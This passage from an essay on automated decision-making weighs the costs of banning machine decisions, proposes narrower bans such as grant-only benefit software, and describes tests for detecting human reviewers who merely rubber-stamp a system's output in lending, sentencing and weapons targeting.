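If the machine does better, refusing to use it hurts people. In the sentencing example, defendants serve 250 unnecessary years. In war, sailors could die because a person had to approve each shot at a swarm of incoming missiles. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that autonomous weapons might also spare civilians, because a machine feels no fear or anger and can wait longer before it fires. This is still a prediction, and an army could program the same machine to fire sooner.

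Legislators can easily overlook the people harmed by a ban on machine decisions. Newspapers can report on a man whom a machine wrongly imprisoned, but they can't identify which defendants would have received shorter sentences from one. Anyone proposing a ban should therefore estimate the harm it would do. The estimate shows how much others must give up so that somebody can have a human decision, although it will not settle whether the state owes that person one.

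A narrower ban often has fewer drawbacks. Suppose a benefits agency receives 100,000 claims a year, and claimants wait ten months for an official to decide. In 60,000 cases, the claimant clearly qualifies. If software were allowed to grant those claims immediately but never to refuse one, officials would have 40,000 left to decide, and the wait might fall to about four months. An official would still decide every claim that might be refused. The agency would pay some claims by mistake, but it could estimate how many by checking a sample.

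### When the human only signs

An organisation can try to avoid a ban on automated decisions by having an employee sign each one. Reviewers often miss a machine's errors, so the signature may change nothing. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a decision. It also argues that a company can meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still make what counts as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

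In Britain, a decision is not solely automated if a person has "meaningful" involvement in it, and ministers can define what that means. Critics quoted in *Unequal Uncertainty* fear that this encourages token involvement, as it would if the definition required only a named reviewer and a signature.

The Court of Justice considered how often a low score led to a refusal, rather than who signed the refusal. But a careful loan officer would also agree with an accurate score most of the time, so frequent agreement doesn't show that the officer is merely following it. A regulator could check whether anything else in the file affects the officer's decision. It could take 100 low-scoring applicants whose files show that the score is wrong, perhaps because the agency recorded a repaid debt as unpaid, and 100 whose files support the score. An officer who refuses 98 in each group is following the score,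 while one who approves 70 of the first group and five of the second is using the rest of the file to decide.

An army could run the same test in exercises by placing civilian vehicles among the targets its software proposes. An operator who approves 80 targets an hour has 45 seconds for each. If the operator approves the civilian vehicles as readily as the military ones, the weapon is choosing its own targets, and any ban on autonomous weapons should cover it. The army or the bank should have to produce this evidence, because outsiders cannot see how its staff work.

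Catching a system's errors is enough if the concern is reliability, but not if one person owes the decision to another. A judge who copies the system's sentence has not judged the defendant, even if the sentence is correct. To judge the defendant, the judge would have to hear the case and choose a sentence before seeing the system's answer, which would save the court little time.
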